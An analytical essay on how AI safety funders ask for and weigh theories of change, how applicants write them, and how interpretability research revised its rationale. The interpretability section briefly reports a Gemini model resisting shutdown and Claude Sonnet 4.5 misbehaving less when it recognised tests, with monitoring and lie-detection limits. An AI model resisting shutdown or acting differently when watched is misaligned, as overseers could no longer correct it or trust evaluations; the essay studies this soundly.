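In the 2023 guide where it called a theory of change "table-stakes", Charity Entrepreneurship wrote that nonprofits, including effective altruist ones, very commonly had no public theory of change or a poor one. It also warned against "set and forget", where an organisation writes its theory very early and never looks at it again. Charity Entrepreneurship gave no count, and it teaches the method in its own courses, so it had some interest in finding a need for it. The EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, uses the guide's summary to define the term.

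Most of the guide came from aid, including the chain of steps and assumptions and one of its two main examples, J-PAL's immunisation camps. Its advice to start from the impact and work backwards guards against retrofitting, because planners have to ask which activity the evidence best supports.

Effective altruists added an emphasis on numbers. The guide recommends that writers show how confident they are in each step, ideally with explicit probabilities, and then base a cost-effectiveness analysis on the chain. Economists in aid already calculated cost-effectiveness, as J-PAL did for the camps, but it was less usual to expect this from an organisation asking for a grant.

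In an invented example, a think tank wants $300,000 to draft a law requiring companies to test AI models before release. It estimates a 50% chance that legislators' staff will read the draft, a 10% chance that they will then put it in a bill, a 20% chance that the bill will pass, and a 50% chance that the tests will catch the dangers they are meant to catch. Multiplying these gives a 0.5% chance of success, or $60 million per working law. A funder can compare that with other ways to spend the money, and can see that the second step, the least likely, is the one to ask about. But the result is fragile, because if each of the four estimates is twice as high as it should be, the true cost per working law is $960 million.

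The guide's other main example is closer to most of what AI safety funders see. A research organisation may have an unstated plan to review the literature, find useful insights and publish them. That plan doesn't explain why anyone's life would improve. One young charity's plan was better because it included taking the findings to particular people and organisations. Charity Entrepreneurship still wanted more steps, because those organisations would have to understand the evidence, value it and change what they do.

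### What the forms ask for

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest AI safety funder. Its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, lists theory of change first among six criteria. The smaller AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) also puts it first in *Our grantmaking process*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money mainly from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, was already asking applicants for a "plan for impact" in 2020. Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, is a platform where several funders share applications and evaluators. Mousa (2026), in *Coefficient Giving RFP*, announced a call on global health in a world transformed by AI. The call excludes work focused on catastrophic risk, but it shows Coefficient Giving's recent wording.

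| Funder | What it asks about impact | Length or time |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | A "plausible strategy" for reducing catastrophic risk that justifies the proposed activities | One hour for the expression of interest; 2–6 hours for a full proposal |
| Coefficient Giving, global health (Mousa) | How research would lead to "direct real-world impact" | 2,000 characters at the first stage |
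| ARM Fund | "A concrete vision" of how the work would reduce AI risk | Not specified |
| SFF, 2020 form and a later one, since replaced | A plan for improving humanity's long-term prospects over the next few years | One to three sentences, at most 1,000 characters |
| Lightcone Commons | No separate question; applicants describe the work, their use of the money and the people involved | Free-form |

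None of these funders asks for a diagram, although Charity Entrepreneurship treats one as the usual form of a theory of change. They do not all require prose either. SFF asked for sentences and Mousa's call has a character limit, but the ARM Fund's criteria do not specify a format, and Lightcone Commons lets applicants structure their answers however they like.

Prose can briefly give the reasons that a logic model leaves out. A plain statement of how the Rajasthan camps were meant to save lives, with the assumption at each step, takes about 125 words. It would fit in SFF's 1,000 characters but leave almost no room for evidence. A missing step is also harder to notice in a paragraph than in a row of boxes. David Reinstein, a reader of Mousa's announcement, asked how much of the theory of change had to fit in the 2,000 characters and how much could wait.

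The suggested times are short too. Coefficient Giving suggested an hour for the expression of interest, "assuming you already have a plan you are excited about", and said it had chosen a short first form to save time for applicants and staff. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, which announced an earlier round run by the people behind Lightcone Commons, told applicants to set out some basic information plainly in one or two hours. Anyone worried about overthinking it could fill in the form on a weekly call. Even a useless answer on one of these forms wastes little time compared with the two years an NGO can spend on a logframe. But a funder can learn only so much from an hour's writing about whether the applicant has planned the work.

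These calls mostly omit the numbers that effective altruists added to theories of change. Coefficient Giving's AI governance criteria include "cost-effectiveness", but the term means whether the budget is reasonable for the planned activities and what burden the project would place on other people, such as taking up evaluators' time. Mousa linked to an explanation of how the funder quantifies impact and told applicants that nobody expected them to do the same. The ARM Fund does not ask for probabilities in its criteria either. These funders have kept the part of the theory of change that came from aid and leave any calculation to their own staff.

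Some funders put more emphasis on delivery. Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) prioritizes projects with concrete milestones and deliverables within one to three years, and strong teams with proven expertise. Applicants would show milestones better with a logframe than with a theory of change.

### How funders decide

Coefficient Giving evaluates applications "holistically". At the first stage it looked mainly at the theory of change and the applicant's track record and strategic judgement, and it usually gave no feedback. Applicants who passed this stage then wrote a full proposal. If that went well, a staff member investigated the grant, and the applicant could still change the plan in discussion with them.

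Julian Hazell was a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team for two and a half years. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) writes that staff give applicants feedback on their theories of change, ask for different budgets, and sometimes make the second half of a grant conditional on milestones. A good grantmaker asks whether a theory is "sound on paper" and also whether this particular team will succeed in carrying it out. Discussing the written theory with applicants is much better than simply filing it, because someone who knows the field questions it while the plan can still change.

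This conversation has two drawbacks. Applicants who need the money have a strong incentive to agree with a grantmaker's suggestions, so the final theory may reflect the grantmaker's beliefs more than the team's. The conversation also reaches only some applicants. Hazell estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants full-time. Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Coefficient Giving has since moved staff away from its AI governance call for proposals so that they can look for gaps in the field themselves. When a grantmaker designs a project and then looks for someone to run it, the theory of change comes from the funder.

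Funders also consider what other people think of the applicant. According to *What's wrong with grantmaking?* (Kim, 2026), a grantmaker has to judge the project's value and, partly from references, the applicant's fit. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, an announcement from another new platform, lists "theory of impact" as essential information for donors alongside references, endorsements and the team's track record. For its earlier round, Lightcone Infrastructure chose about five evaluators partly for their networks, which included applicants and their references. A reference from someone who has worked with the applicant is harder to fake than a paragraph about impact, but it also favours well-connected applicants, as employers' reliance on reputation did on Freelancer.com.

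At the ARM Fund, one fund manager, called the principal investigator, writes an assessment of the application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers are then invited to read the application and the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves a grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants in the same field from 2017 to 2026, used the same scale. Its threshold was between 2.0 and 2.5 for years and later rose to 2.9. An application with scores of +4, +3 and +1 averages 2.7, so the same theory of change would have won a grant under the old threshold but not under the new one.

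The score covers everything, including the theory of change, so an impressive track record can make up for a weak theory of change. The ARM Fund says it will fund a project it believes in even if the case for impact is vague. It may also fund a project in order to learn something. Its team, working through the Long-Term Future Fund, was the first to pay for Robert Miles's explanatory videos about AI safety, partly to find out whether that kind of communication could work. Other funders were sceptical of it at the time. An applicant proposing such a project does not need to claim certainty, because resolving the doubt is part of the reason to fund it.

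On Lightcone Commons, each evaluator ranks projects in the order they would fund them, and each funder decides how much money should follow each evaluator's list. If two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Evaluators can use any method, can ignore applications outside their expertise, and don't have to explain their rankings, although the platform encourages them to. Suppose one of three evaluators loves an application and the other two see no value in it. At the ARM Fund, scores of +5, 0 and 0 average 1.7, and the application fails. Lightcone Commons has no average or threshold, so a theory of change that convinces only one evaluator could still get the project funded if enough money followed that person's list.

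The platform's founder, Oliver Habryka, wrote in an announcement that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively, which often makes evaluation adversarial. Before an evaluator opens an application, staff have given it several star ratings, and it has a score from Pangram, which detects AI-written text. Neither the ratings nor the score measures whether the applicant's theory of change is right.

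SFF uses a similar system of rankings in its 2026 rounds, in which it planned to distribute $20–40 million. Its evaluators must at least skim every application that has received a small early grant from one of SFF's advisers. A short plan for impact may matter most at this stage, by helping evaluators decide which applications to read closely, even if it has little influence on the final ranking.

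The clearest statement of what these funds rely on is in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, which announced the end of the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026. The fund closed because its managers wanted to do other work. A new team could have kept the name, but the fund's departing head decided against this because its record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement". This suggests that the fund relied more on those people than on written criteria, which a new team could have taken over.

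The same announcement shows that a grant can fail for reasons no theory of change would address. Grants to individuals, to companies, or for work close to policy took extra time and created legal risk for the fund's parent organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism. The departing head had increasingly decided what the fund would consider with those limits in mind.

### The Center for AI Policy's rejections

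Jason Green-Lowe has provided the most detailed public evidence of what funders tell unsuccessful applicants. He led the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an American group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws. CAIP shut down in 2025 when it could no longer pay its staff. Green-Lowe then published funders' rejection emails and argued that the funders apply no formal criteria to most AI governance applications.

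Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, sent the most informative email. It praised CAIP's policy thinking but said that the group's "counterfactual impact" (the difference it made beyond what would have happened anyway) did not clear an "especially high bar" for lobbying organisations. Donations to such groups are scarce, partly because their tax treatment is less favourable. Open Philanthropy also doubted CAIP's political skills and found its lobbying record better than expected but not good enough. The email contained no scores or benchmarks and did not mention CAIP's theory of change, the first of the funder's published criteria.

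Other funders explained less. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, wrote that its donors could not fund every promising opportunity. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard letter. SFF forwarded anonymous comments from its evaluators, one of whom had mainly deferred to people in Washington.

One of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers did discuss the case with Green-Lowe in 2025. The manager mainly worried that CAIP blurred the difference between AI that is merely unreliable and AI that could kill everyone, and that it might trade honesty for influence. Green-Lowe pointed to three recent articles in which CAIP had plainly stated its fear of extinction, and says the manager did not respond to them directly. When asked whether the fund had formal written criteria, the manager said of course not, and doubted that "a single functional fund in the world" did. The manager added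 that the fund deliberately chose people with different principles, and that the manager's own principles were spread across many online comments.

The manager was wrong about other funds. Green-Lowe had spent five years helping American counties award money for homelessness services, where federal law required published scoring, and NIH also scores its applications. Green-Lowe proposes a written rubric that awards points for each criterion. But the point about different principles is serious, because shared weights could average out the disagreements that the fund wanted.

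Green-Lowe's general claim is also too strong. Coefficient Giving and the ARM Fund both publish criteria, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave every application a score. But applicants cannot find out how much each criterion counts or what would satisfy it. Green-Lowe asked how many meetings with congressional officials or press mentions would have justified the $2 million spent on CAIP, and never got an answer.

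Green-Lowe was not neutral. CAIP had just lost its funding, and Green-Lowe wanted funders to move money from research to political advocacy and offered to return to work if someone would pay for it. But Green-Lowe printed the main emails instead of summarising them, and sent the five largest funders a draft a week before publication. Several people offered corrections, but Green-Lowe thought none of them changed the main point.

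The emails are good evidence of how little funders tell applicants, but much weaker evidence of how funders decide. People keep rejection letters short and polite, and the funder may have discussed CAIP's theory at length in its own notes. Hazell describes grantmakers writing up recommendations for senior colleagues, but Green-Lowe had no such document to examine. A funder may also have left the theory of change out of an email because it found nothing wrong with the theory.

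A theory of change can serve as a hurdle. A bad one might get an application rejected, while a good one merely lets the funder move on to track record and references. In that case, it would make sense for applicants to take the question seriously but not to polish the answer. A funder could check this by having staff record their opinion of the theory before they see who wrote it. If the final decision usually followed the applicant's track record when that opinion pointed the other way, the theory would have little influence. No funder has published such a comparison.

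Green-Lowe's account also suggests that funders make limited use of explicit numbers. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once proposed measuring projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, so a project that cut the risk by 0.01% would score 100. By 2025 the manager had come to think that such calculations are very hard to get right and that funders mostly have to make their best qualitative guess. Longview, however, says it gives donors quantitative predictions with the grants it recommends. But if the manager's view is as common among grantmakers as the manager believed, funders grant much AI safety money without the calculation that Charity Entrepreneurship wanted a theory of change to support.

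So an applicant may have to supply a theory of change that has little effect on the decision. UKRI said something similar about Pathways to Impact when it scrapped the form. Less effort is wasted here because the answers are shorter. The low weight would also give applicants less reason to exaggerate if they knew about it, but an applicant who sees "theory of change" at the top of a list of criteria will reasonably assume that it matters most.

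### Funders without a published theory

A funder needs some idea of where the field should be going to judge whether a project's theory of change aims at the right outcome. Charity Entrepreneurship therefore advised foundations to write their own theories of change as well. It noted that a foundation can do good in ways that no grantee's theory includes, such as keeping a young charity alive until it can grow or persuading other donors to give. It also warned that a foundation with a narrow theory can become anchored to one view of the problem.

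John M. Bridge, a donor, reported giving less often to EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, partly because of the lack of "a clearly stated theory of change". Bridge complained that the fund mostly paid for obscure AI safety research and left donors to infer why. Even a sentence saying that good academic research would build the field and help make advanced AI safe would have partly answered this complaint. Bridge assumed that the managers had thought about the question privately, but thought it was a lot to ask people to put thousands of pounds a year into a "black box".

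Kim's complaint is broader. After talking to grantmakers at major funders, Kim concluded that nobody seems to judge proposals against an explicit, written strategy. Kim does not say how many grantmakers were consulted, and was developing a course for grantmakers at the time. Hazell describes colleagues writing internal memos on strategic priorities, so some funders may have more on paper than Kim's contacts described. Even when a funder has a strategy document, its grants may not follow it, as Patrizi and Heid Thompson found in their work on older foundations.

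Some funding organisations have good reasons for not having a single theory of change. The ARM Fund says that its managers disagree about which dangers AI poses, when they might arise and how to reduce them, and that it values this range of opinion. Lightcone Commons brings together funders with different goals, so no single theory could describe them all. Individual managers and funders could still publish their own views, as Tallinn has done.

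Applicants have a harder time when funders don't write these views down. Coefficient Giving told applicants that being familiar with the perspective behind its AI grants would probably improve their chances, and gave them some reading to help, though it also expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. When a funder's reasoning exists only in conversations and scattered comments, outsiders have to guess what a convincing theory would look like, while people who meet grantmakers socially can ask them.

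EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, has been more open about its reasoning from the start. Its launch announcement sets out what amounts to a theory of change for the fund itself. EA Funds expects much more money to reach AI safety soon, and thinks the field has too few organisations able to spend it well. It also thinks more people would found organisations if they could get a small grant quickly and without an introduction, and that some of those organisations would grow enough to absorb the larger sums. The fund typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000 to people starting something new. Loïc Watine, the director of EA Funds since January 2026, came from Innovations for Poverty Action, which has long tested this sort of reasoning in aid.

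Several of these steps could fail. The money might not come, or people put off by months of uncertain fundraising might not make good founders. But an outsider could check the theory in a few years by counting how many of the funded organisations still exist and how much money they have received from larger funders. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on what it funds and why, with the first due before the end of 2026, and has asked people to judge the fund by those reports.

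## Whether AI safety applicants write and work to their stated theories

AI safety applicants may have only an hour or two to explain how their project will help, and some find it hard to answer truthfully. Elizabeth van Nostrand described this difficulty in the 2023 essay *Grant applications and grand narratives*. Van Nostrand had applied to Lightspeed Grants, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF, typically for narrow projects, such as giving nutrition tests to vegans in effective altruism to see whether they had a problem. Lightspeed and the Long-Term Future Fund both asked what impact a project would have "on the world", and the nutrition tests felt "small and sad" next to that question.

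Van Nostrand felt an urge to make things up and to claim more impact, with more certainty, than seemed true. Van Nostrand then felt an urge to quit, because lying was wrong and writing the true answer felt impossible. Yet van Nostrand believed in the project and thought it much more likely to succeed than vaguely specified research on making AI safe.

### Pressure on the answer and on the project

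The form nearly changed one project as well as its description. Van Nostrand asked Lightspeed to fund a review of the research on stimulants and, while filling in the form, added a plan to develop a protocol people could use to test their own medication. Van Nostrand would have been delighted if somebody else had developed the protocol, but did not want the job and removed it before submitting. The questions about how a project might expand contributed more to this addition than the question about impact did. If the protocol had stayed in, van Nostrand would have had to do unwanted work or ignore part of the plan from the first day.

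Another application succeeded with hardly any theory of change. Van Nostrand wrote that the project would improve "epistemics" (roughly, how well people reason) in effective altruism, but did not explain why that would matter. Stopping there felt safe because van Nostrand had a good idea of how the judges thought and Lightspeed had told applicants it would ask follow-up questions. Someone with an equally good project who didn't know the judges would have had more trouble deciding how much to explain.

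Several people urged a friend of van Nostrand's who organised community events to apply for funding, because they thought the events helped people who work on existential risk. But the friend liked organising for its own sake, and felt bad about justifying it as a way to prevent a catastrophe. Van Nostrand thought such people can be the best for the job, because participants benefit from an organiser who cares about them.

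All this comes from one applicant, van Nostrand, who admitted having no idea how representative these experiences were. It is evidence that the question puts pressure on some honest people, but little evidence of how many give in, since van Nostrand reports mostly resisting it.

One reader of the essay replied that people will exaggerate their projects in any grant competition, because every funder wants high impact per dollar. Removing the question would leave this pressure in place. The reader thought the funders almost certainly had a "well-tuned bullshit detector", which gives applicants a reason not to try to fool the funder or themselves.

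Van Nostrand had already pointed out that funders cannot correct for people who are too intimidated to apply, and even a good detector does not solve this. A funder that knows applicants inflate their estimates can also penalise the honest ones. Suppose three applicants have equally good projects, each with a 10% chance of success. Two write 30% and the third writes 10%. A reviewer who divides every figure by three will judge the two exaggerators correctly but give the honest applicant about a 3% chance. To avoid this, the reviewer has to work out who is exaggerating, which is much harder than knowing that people exaggerate.

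Another reader made a better argument for the question. It is easy to explain convincingly how some projects, such as monitoring wastewater for new pandemics, could affect the whole world. If an applicant can't do this, it may be because the project won't have such effects, and a fund for reducing existential risk should want to know that.

Van Nostrand answered that the quality of an applicant's reasoning matters more than the size of the vision. Accurate reasoning that improves with feedback is best when it supports a big goal, but even with a modest goal it beats mediocre reasoning with a grand vision. A funder that rewards grand visions too much will select applicants who reason worse and will also lead applicants to reason worse. The reader largely agreed, and thought their remaining disagreement depended on how well grantmakers already select for good reasoning. That seems right, but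 neither had data on how well grantmakers do this.

Tom Barnes, a manager of EA Funds' Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, said that one mistake applicants make is optimising for their chance of getting the grant instead of for impact. The fund supports the effective altruism community and is not an AI safety fund, but it also gives small grants on the basis of short applications. Barnes called the problem "a tricky one", because people who believe in their project have a good reason to want it funded. Still, Barnes wanted applicants to be open about weaknesses, and the fund told them not to try to "sell" their proposals.

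Barnes also listed unclear theories of change as a mistake, and very rarely thought that an applicant had spent too much time on the path to impact. An applicant could follow all of this advice by thinking harder about the project and then writing down their doubts. An applicant who only polished the theory would also seem to have followed the advice about clarity, unless the reviewer knew which doubts were missing. Barnes did not estimate how many applicants only polish their theories.

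### Interpretability and its many reasons

Retrofitting is hard to find in grant applications because most of them are private, but interpretability research offers a public test. Interpretability researchers study an AI model's internal numbers to try to work out what is going on inside it, and those who do "mechanistic" interpretability have tried to reverse-engineer how the model works. They have published their reasons for this work, other people have criticized those reasons, and two leading teams have since changed direction.

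*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) collected 19 arguments for how interpretability research might reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. For example, developers could check a finished model for deception before releasing it, regulators could write better rules if they had tools for auditing models, and companies might trust each other more if they could inspect each other's systems. Neel Nanda was already an interpretability researcher and had heard these arguments from others. One entry was the question "do we even need a theory of impact?", on the grounds that it was hard to imagine that understanding these systems would not help.

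Other evidence also suggests that for many people the work came before the theory. *Impact stories for model internals* describes an exercise from a summer 2023 workshop for AI researchers. Many attendees were already excited about studying the insides of models, and the organiser wanted to help them think through what they were aiming for and why.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who helped run training courses in AI safety, reported in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that 14 of the 16 projects at the end of one advanced course in June 2023 were about interpretability. Hackathons on the subject drew about three times as many participants as hackathons on other subjects. Segerie had followed a similar path, starting with a background in mathematics and machine learning, looking for a way to reuse it, and ending up in interpretability "without asking too many questions".

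This is retrofitting, but Nanda did not write the list to win a grant. It took one to three hours, and Nanda shared it as scattered, early thoughts. Writing the reasons down also lets people test them, as Weiss had hoped.

A list of 19 theories is hard to test, though. Unlike an extra step in a causal chain, which makes success less likely, an extra theory makes it more likely that at least one is right. If the 19 theories were independent and each had a 10% chance of being right, there would be an 86% chance that at least one was right. A researcher could then give up several of them and be only slightly less confident. However, the theories are not independent, because many of them assume that researchers will come to understand large models in some detail, and would fail together if that assumption were wrong.

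Nanda considered the variety an advantage. Reviewing the list later, Nanda was unsure how much researchers should think about theories of impact day to day rather than just do good science. Either way, having several in mind seemed better to Nanda than working backwards from one "specific and fragile theory of change".

Segerie thought that aiming at many goals at once was a good way to achieve none of them, and argued that for almost any goal on the list there was probably an easier method that did not involve looking inside the model. Segerie pressed this hardest on deception, which was generally the main motive for the research. One researcher had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against a deceptive model, and the field had reached level two. If a company did catch a model deceiving people, Segerie expected it to have used ordinary prompting.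 The research could also do harm, by helping companies build more powerful AI or by giving them a false sense of control, so a theory of impact should explain why the benefits outweigh such costs. (Segerie deliberately made some of these claims too strong, to start a discussion.)

### How the case for interpretability changed

By December 2025, Nanda was at Google DeepMind, whose mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had spent the past year moving away from complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) gave disappointing progress as one reason. It proposed that researchers start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then find a "proxy task", a test on today's models that would show whether they were making progress.

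Their account of sparse autoencoders shows why they thought this was necessary. Researchers train these tools to split a model's internal activity into separate, understandable concepts, and the team spent much of 2024 on them. They measured progress mainly by how accurately an autoencoder could reproduce the original activity with only a few concepts active at a time. The scores improved, but nobody knew how accurate an autoencoder needed to be or what the improvement made possible. The team then ran practical tests. They had predicted that detectors built from these concepts would work better on unfamiliar data, but the detectors mostly didn't. The team gave the technique a lower priority, though they still found it useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model.

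Like the aid charity that counted toilets, the team had an indicator for an output but had not tested whether the output led to the outcome. When they tested the link and it failed, they changed the work, so their theory of change affected what they did and was not just a ritual document.

One of Nanda and colleagues' examples fits Segerie's argument, but they did not concede all of it. They read the written reasoning of Google's Gemini model and changed its instructions, and found that it sometimes resisted being shut down because it was confused about which instruction had priority. Another of their examples counts against Segerie's argument. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to zero because the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's interpretability researchers then altered its internal activity to make it less aware of being tested,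 and the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues thought it would have been hard to get this result by making the tests more realistic.

The case for interpretability changed again in 2026. Jack Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also moved from trying to fully understand models in the long term to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His reasons were more hopeful than the DeepMind team's. Models had misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators needed to know what a model had been "thinking" at the time. The newest models could also do more reasoning without writing it down. Segerie had argued in 2023 that monitoring a model's written reasoning would be far easier than probing its insides. By late 2026, one of the main arguments for interpretability was that this alternative had weakened,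 an argument that wasn't among the 19 on Nanda's list.

Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda believes the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead. Some researchers still hold the original theory. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the field misread the evidence that had made networks look hopelessly tangled, and that the outlook may be far better than people feared. He calls this a working hypothesis. So the DeepMind and Anthropic teams may have been wrong to change course, but that would not make their earlier theories ritual documents.

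These two teams get their money from their employers rather than from grants, so fear of losing a grant can't explain why they took up interpretability before they had a settled reason, or why they kept to ambitious reverse-engineering as long as they did. Interest in the puzzle explains some of it, and Nanda and colleagues warn repeatedly that intellectually satisfying work easily draws people in. Company teams also have reason to impress outsiders. Segerie felt that some safety research at the big companies served to make their other work look legitimate, but offered little evidence for this. If true, it would be a case of decoupling that doesn't involve grants.

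Segerie also noted that Redwood Research, a nonprofit, and Conjecture, a start-up, had partly moved away from interpretability by August 2023, more than two years before the DeepMind team's announcement. Segerie suspected, but did not know, that Redwood had found better ways of reaching the same goals. These two cases are a reason to doubt that teams with outside funders always keep the theory they started with, but they are too few to show whether outside funding makes a team quicker or slower to change its mind.

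Using this case also creates a selection problem. In a comment on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, a longtime critic of the field thanked Nanda for publishing the reasons for the pivot and added, "Most people pivot quietly." If so, the public record will make researchers look more candid about failed theories than they are.

Another commenter objected to choosing research by its theory of change, arguing that nobody could have written one in advance for the most important breakthroughs. Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before inventing it. Someone else replied that most progress comes from modest steps towards known goals. They may both be right, since the first was describing the greatest discoveries and the second typical progress. But the objection matters to funders, because a researcher whose work is too exploratory to have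 an honest theory of change will invent one afterwards to fit the work if the application form requires it.

### Theories that reviewers supplied

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* might be a good place to start comparing AI safety researchers' theories with their work. Arb Research produced the review, the third annual survey of the field, with funding from Coefficient Giving. Entries on its website have a line headed "Theory of Change", which seems to be what such a comparison needs.

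The survey, however, is organised by research agenda. According to its *Methodology*, an agenda can span many papers and organisations, and one of the largest has no leader and is not considered an agenda by the people working on it. In many cases, therefore, no single organisation could have written the theory of change. The reviewers divided about 70 agendas among themselves and spent about two hours on each entry.

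Two of the entries even use the same passage of about 80 words as their theory of change, though they cover different techniques. *Inoculation prompting* covers prompting a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it will not learn to misbehave in general. *Inference-time: Steering* covers methods that alter a model's internal activity while it is running. Most of the shared passage lists assumptions, for example that relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment. It leaves out the steps by which either technique would make AI safer. People who fill in logframes, by contrast, tend to set out the steps and neglect the assumptions.

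The entry on *Pragmatic interpretability* lists steps but no assumptions. In it, researchers apply their skills to concrete problems, quickly develop tools for monitoring and control, and so have an immediate, measurable effect on safety. Nanda and colleagues are more careful in their own account. They warn, for instance, that a lie detector might do very well on a proxy task by catching only models that openly admit to lying, and then miss a model that was really scheming.

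Ten of the reviewers' friends in AI safety read the draft, and the reviewers asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best, but the published review still contained mistakes. Someone from the firm AE Studio pointed out that the titles of all three outputs listed for its approach were not those of real papers or posts, although the links were correct. The address given for a published criticism was a placeholder. When asked separately about AI assistance, the reviewers said that they had written the review themselves and had disclosed how they used LLMs.

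So these theories mostly show how well-informed outsiders understand a line of research, which is useful to a newcomer. But an auditor who treated them as promises could accuse a team of departing from a theory it had never seen.

### Plans and work in three public records

Better evidence comes from MATS, a grant-funded programme that trains AI safety researchers. Nanda and colleagues supervised several projects there and describe how each project's plan developed.

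Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang started with a theory of change, which was to give developers more control over what a model learns from its training data. Sometimes the data contain a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove, such as hints that the model is in training. In their test, every training example contained such a cue, and they had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several methods failed and they had gone through several datasets, they found they could block the unwanted concepts inside the model during training. They kept the same theory and test throughout while changing almost everything else, which is how a theory of change is supposed to work.

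Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using sparse autoencoders to study why models make up facts when they stumbled on internal signals that seemed to show whether the model had any information about a particular person or thing. By changing these signals, they could make a model invent an answer or refuse an easy question. They didn't have something to test until then. In hindsight, Nanda and colleagues think the project mattered more as evidence that sparse autoencoders can discover things than for what it revealed about made-up facts.

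In this second project, the work came first and its importance changed afterwards, which an outsider might take as a sign of ritual. But the supervisors admit this openly, and they limit such projects by having researchers explore for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and move on if they can't then find a test for what they have learned. Adding a theory after the work has begun does less harm if failing to find one can end the project. A charity that writes a theory for its existing reading sessions has seldom agreed to close them if it can't think of one.

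The supervisors call these accounts "stylised" and chose the projects to illustrate their advice. The accounts also don't show whether MATS itself works to the theory it gives its funders. A training programme succeeds if its researchers go on to do useful work they would not have done otherwise, and a few good projects are weak evidence of that. According to Segerie, MATS's places in interpretability were among the most competitive, so many people tried hard to get one, were turned down, and lost motivation. A programme's theory could easily miss this side effect.

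Van Nostrand's nutrition tests are a smaller example. Van Nostrand planned to offer vegans tests and supplements and hoped the benefits would spread by word of mouth, but mostly they did not. But a blog post about iron deficiency did lead a number of senior people in effective altruism to arrange their own tests, and some of them changed their supplements. Van Nostrand had not known in advance that iron would be the main problem, and would have felt uncomfortable writing "impact by motivating others" in an application, in case nobody cared. With hindsight, van Nostrand would prioritise such posts over testing, and has since written an application centred on informative blog posts.

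The project therefore achieved something by a route that was not in its plan. A strict comparison of plan and results would count the word-of-mouth step as a failure and might miss the blog post. The next application shows that van Nostrand had learned from the first. It also suggests that an applicant under pressure to overstate can still leave out a real route to impact because they are embarrassed to mention it.

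The *Shallow review* aims to help people look things up, help new researchers learn their options and the standing criticisms, and help them find people to talk to. The number of links grew from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The reviewers rearranged the categories, added a searchable website, stopped collecting funding figures, and kept a "graveyard" of inactive agendas. They expect the field to outgrow a list compiled by hand and are considering a version that updates continuously. All of this fits their stated purpose, but that purpose is so broad that hardly any improvement to a survey would conflict with it. One reader commented that the review helps every year, which is encouraging, but newcomers who found it too long and gave up are unlikely to have commented.

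These records give uneven evidence on the five signs. Van Nostrand, the MATS researchers and the reviewers seem to have described their own aims, with no sign of a hired fundraiser. All of them revised something after learning from the work. The public record doesn't show whether anyone reread an application before making a decision, or what the funder did when the work changed. Those two signs would reveal most about whether a document was a ritual, but an outsider would need the application, the funder's files and some interviews to check them.

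### How an audit could work

These cases were not chosen at random, and people who write publicly about their research plans are probably more reflective than average. A fair estimate of how many work to their stated theories would need a representative sample of grantees.

Some of the material for an audit already exists. Barnes reported that the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund had no process for evaluating past grants, which Barnes thought was a problem, but it did ask grantees to fill in a short form six months after a grant. When grantees applied again, managers could compare the original plans with what they had done. But grantees have a reason to make their projects look good on the form, because they know the fund may use it to judge their next application, and those whose projects collapsed may never apply again. An outside team would probably have to do the audit, because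 the fund was very short of staff. Barnes estimated that for several months it had less than half of one full-time person.

The auditors could begin with a random sample of funded applications from several AI safety funders, including both one-off grants and renewals, with the applicants' permission. Two people would separately read each application and list the steps the applicant predicted, the assumptions behind them, and what the applicant would presumably do if each assumption failed. They would have to do this before seeing any results, because a vague plan can look like a prediction to someone who knows how the project turned out.

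A year later, a different pair of people who had not read the application would list what the grantee had done, using reports, budgets and published work. The auditors would then compare the two lists and record whether the grantee took, dropped or replaced each step, and whether there was a reason. Replacing a step because an assumption had failed would count as using the theory.

A grantee's work might match its theory only because the theory is vague. A theory such as "we will do research that informs policymakers" fits nearly anything a policy group might do. The auditors could check for this by also comparing each grantee's work with the theory of another grantee in the same field, without telling the coders which pairs were real. If the swapped theories fitted about as well as the real ones, the theories would be too vague to guide anybody.

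Finally, the auditors would interview staff, starting with the last three important decisions, such as hiring someone or dropping a project, and asking what people had consulted when making them. They would bring up the grant application only afterwards, since people who have just seen it are more likely to remember having used it. Bromley and colleagues relied almost entirely on what directors said, so it would help to interview junior staff as well. The auditors should also ask the funder whether it noticed the changes and how it responded.

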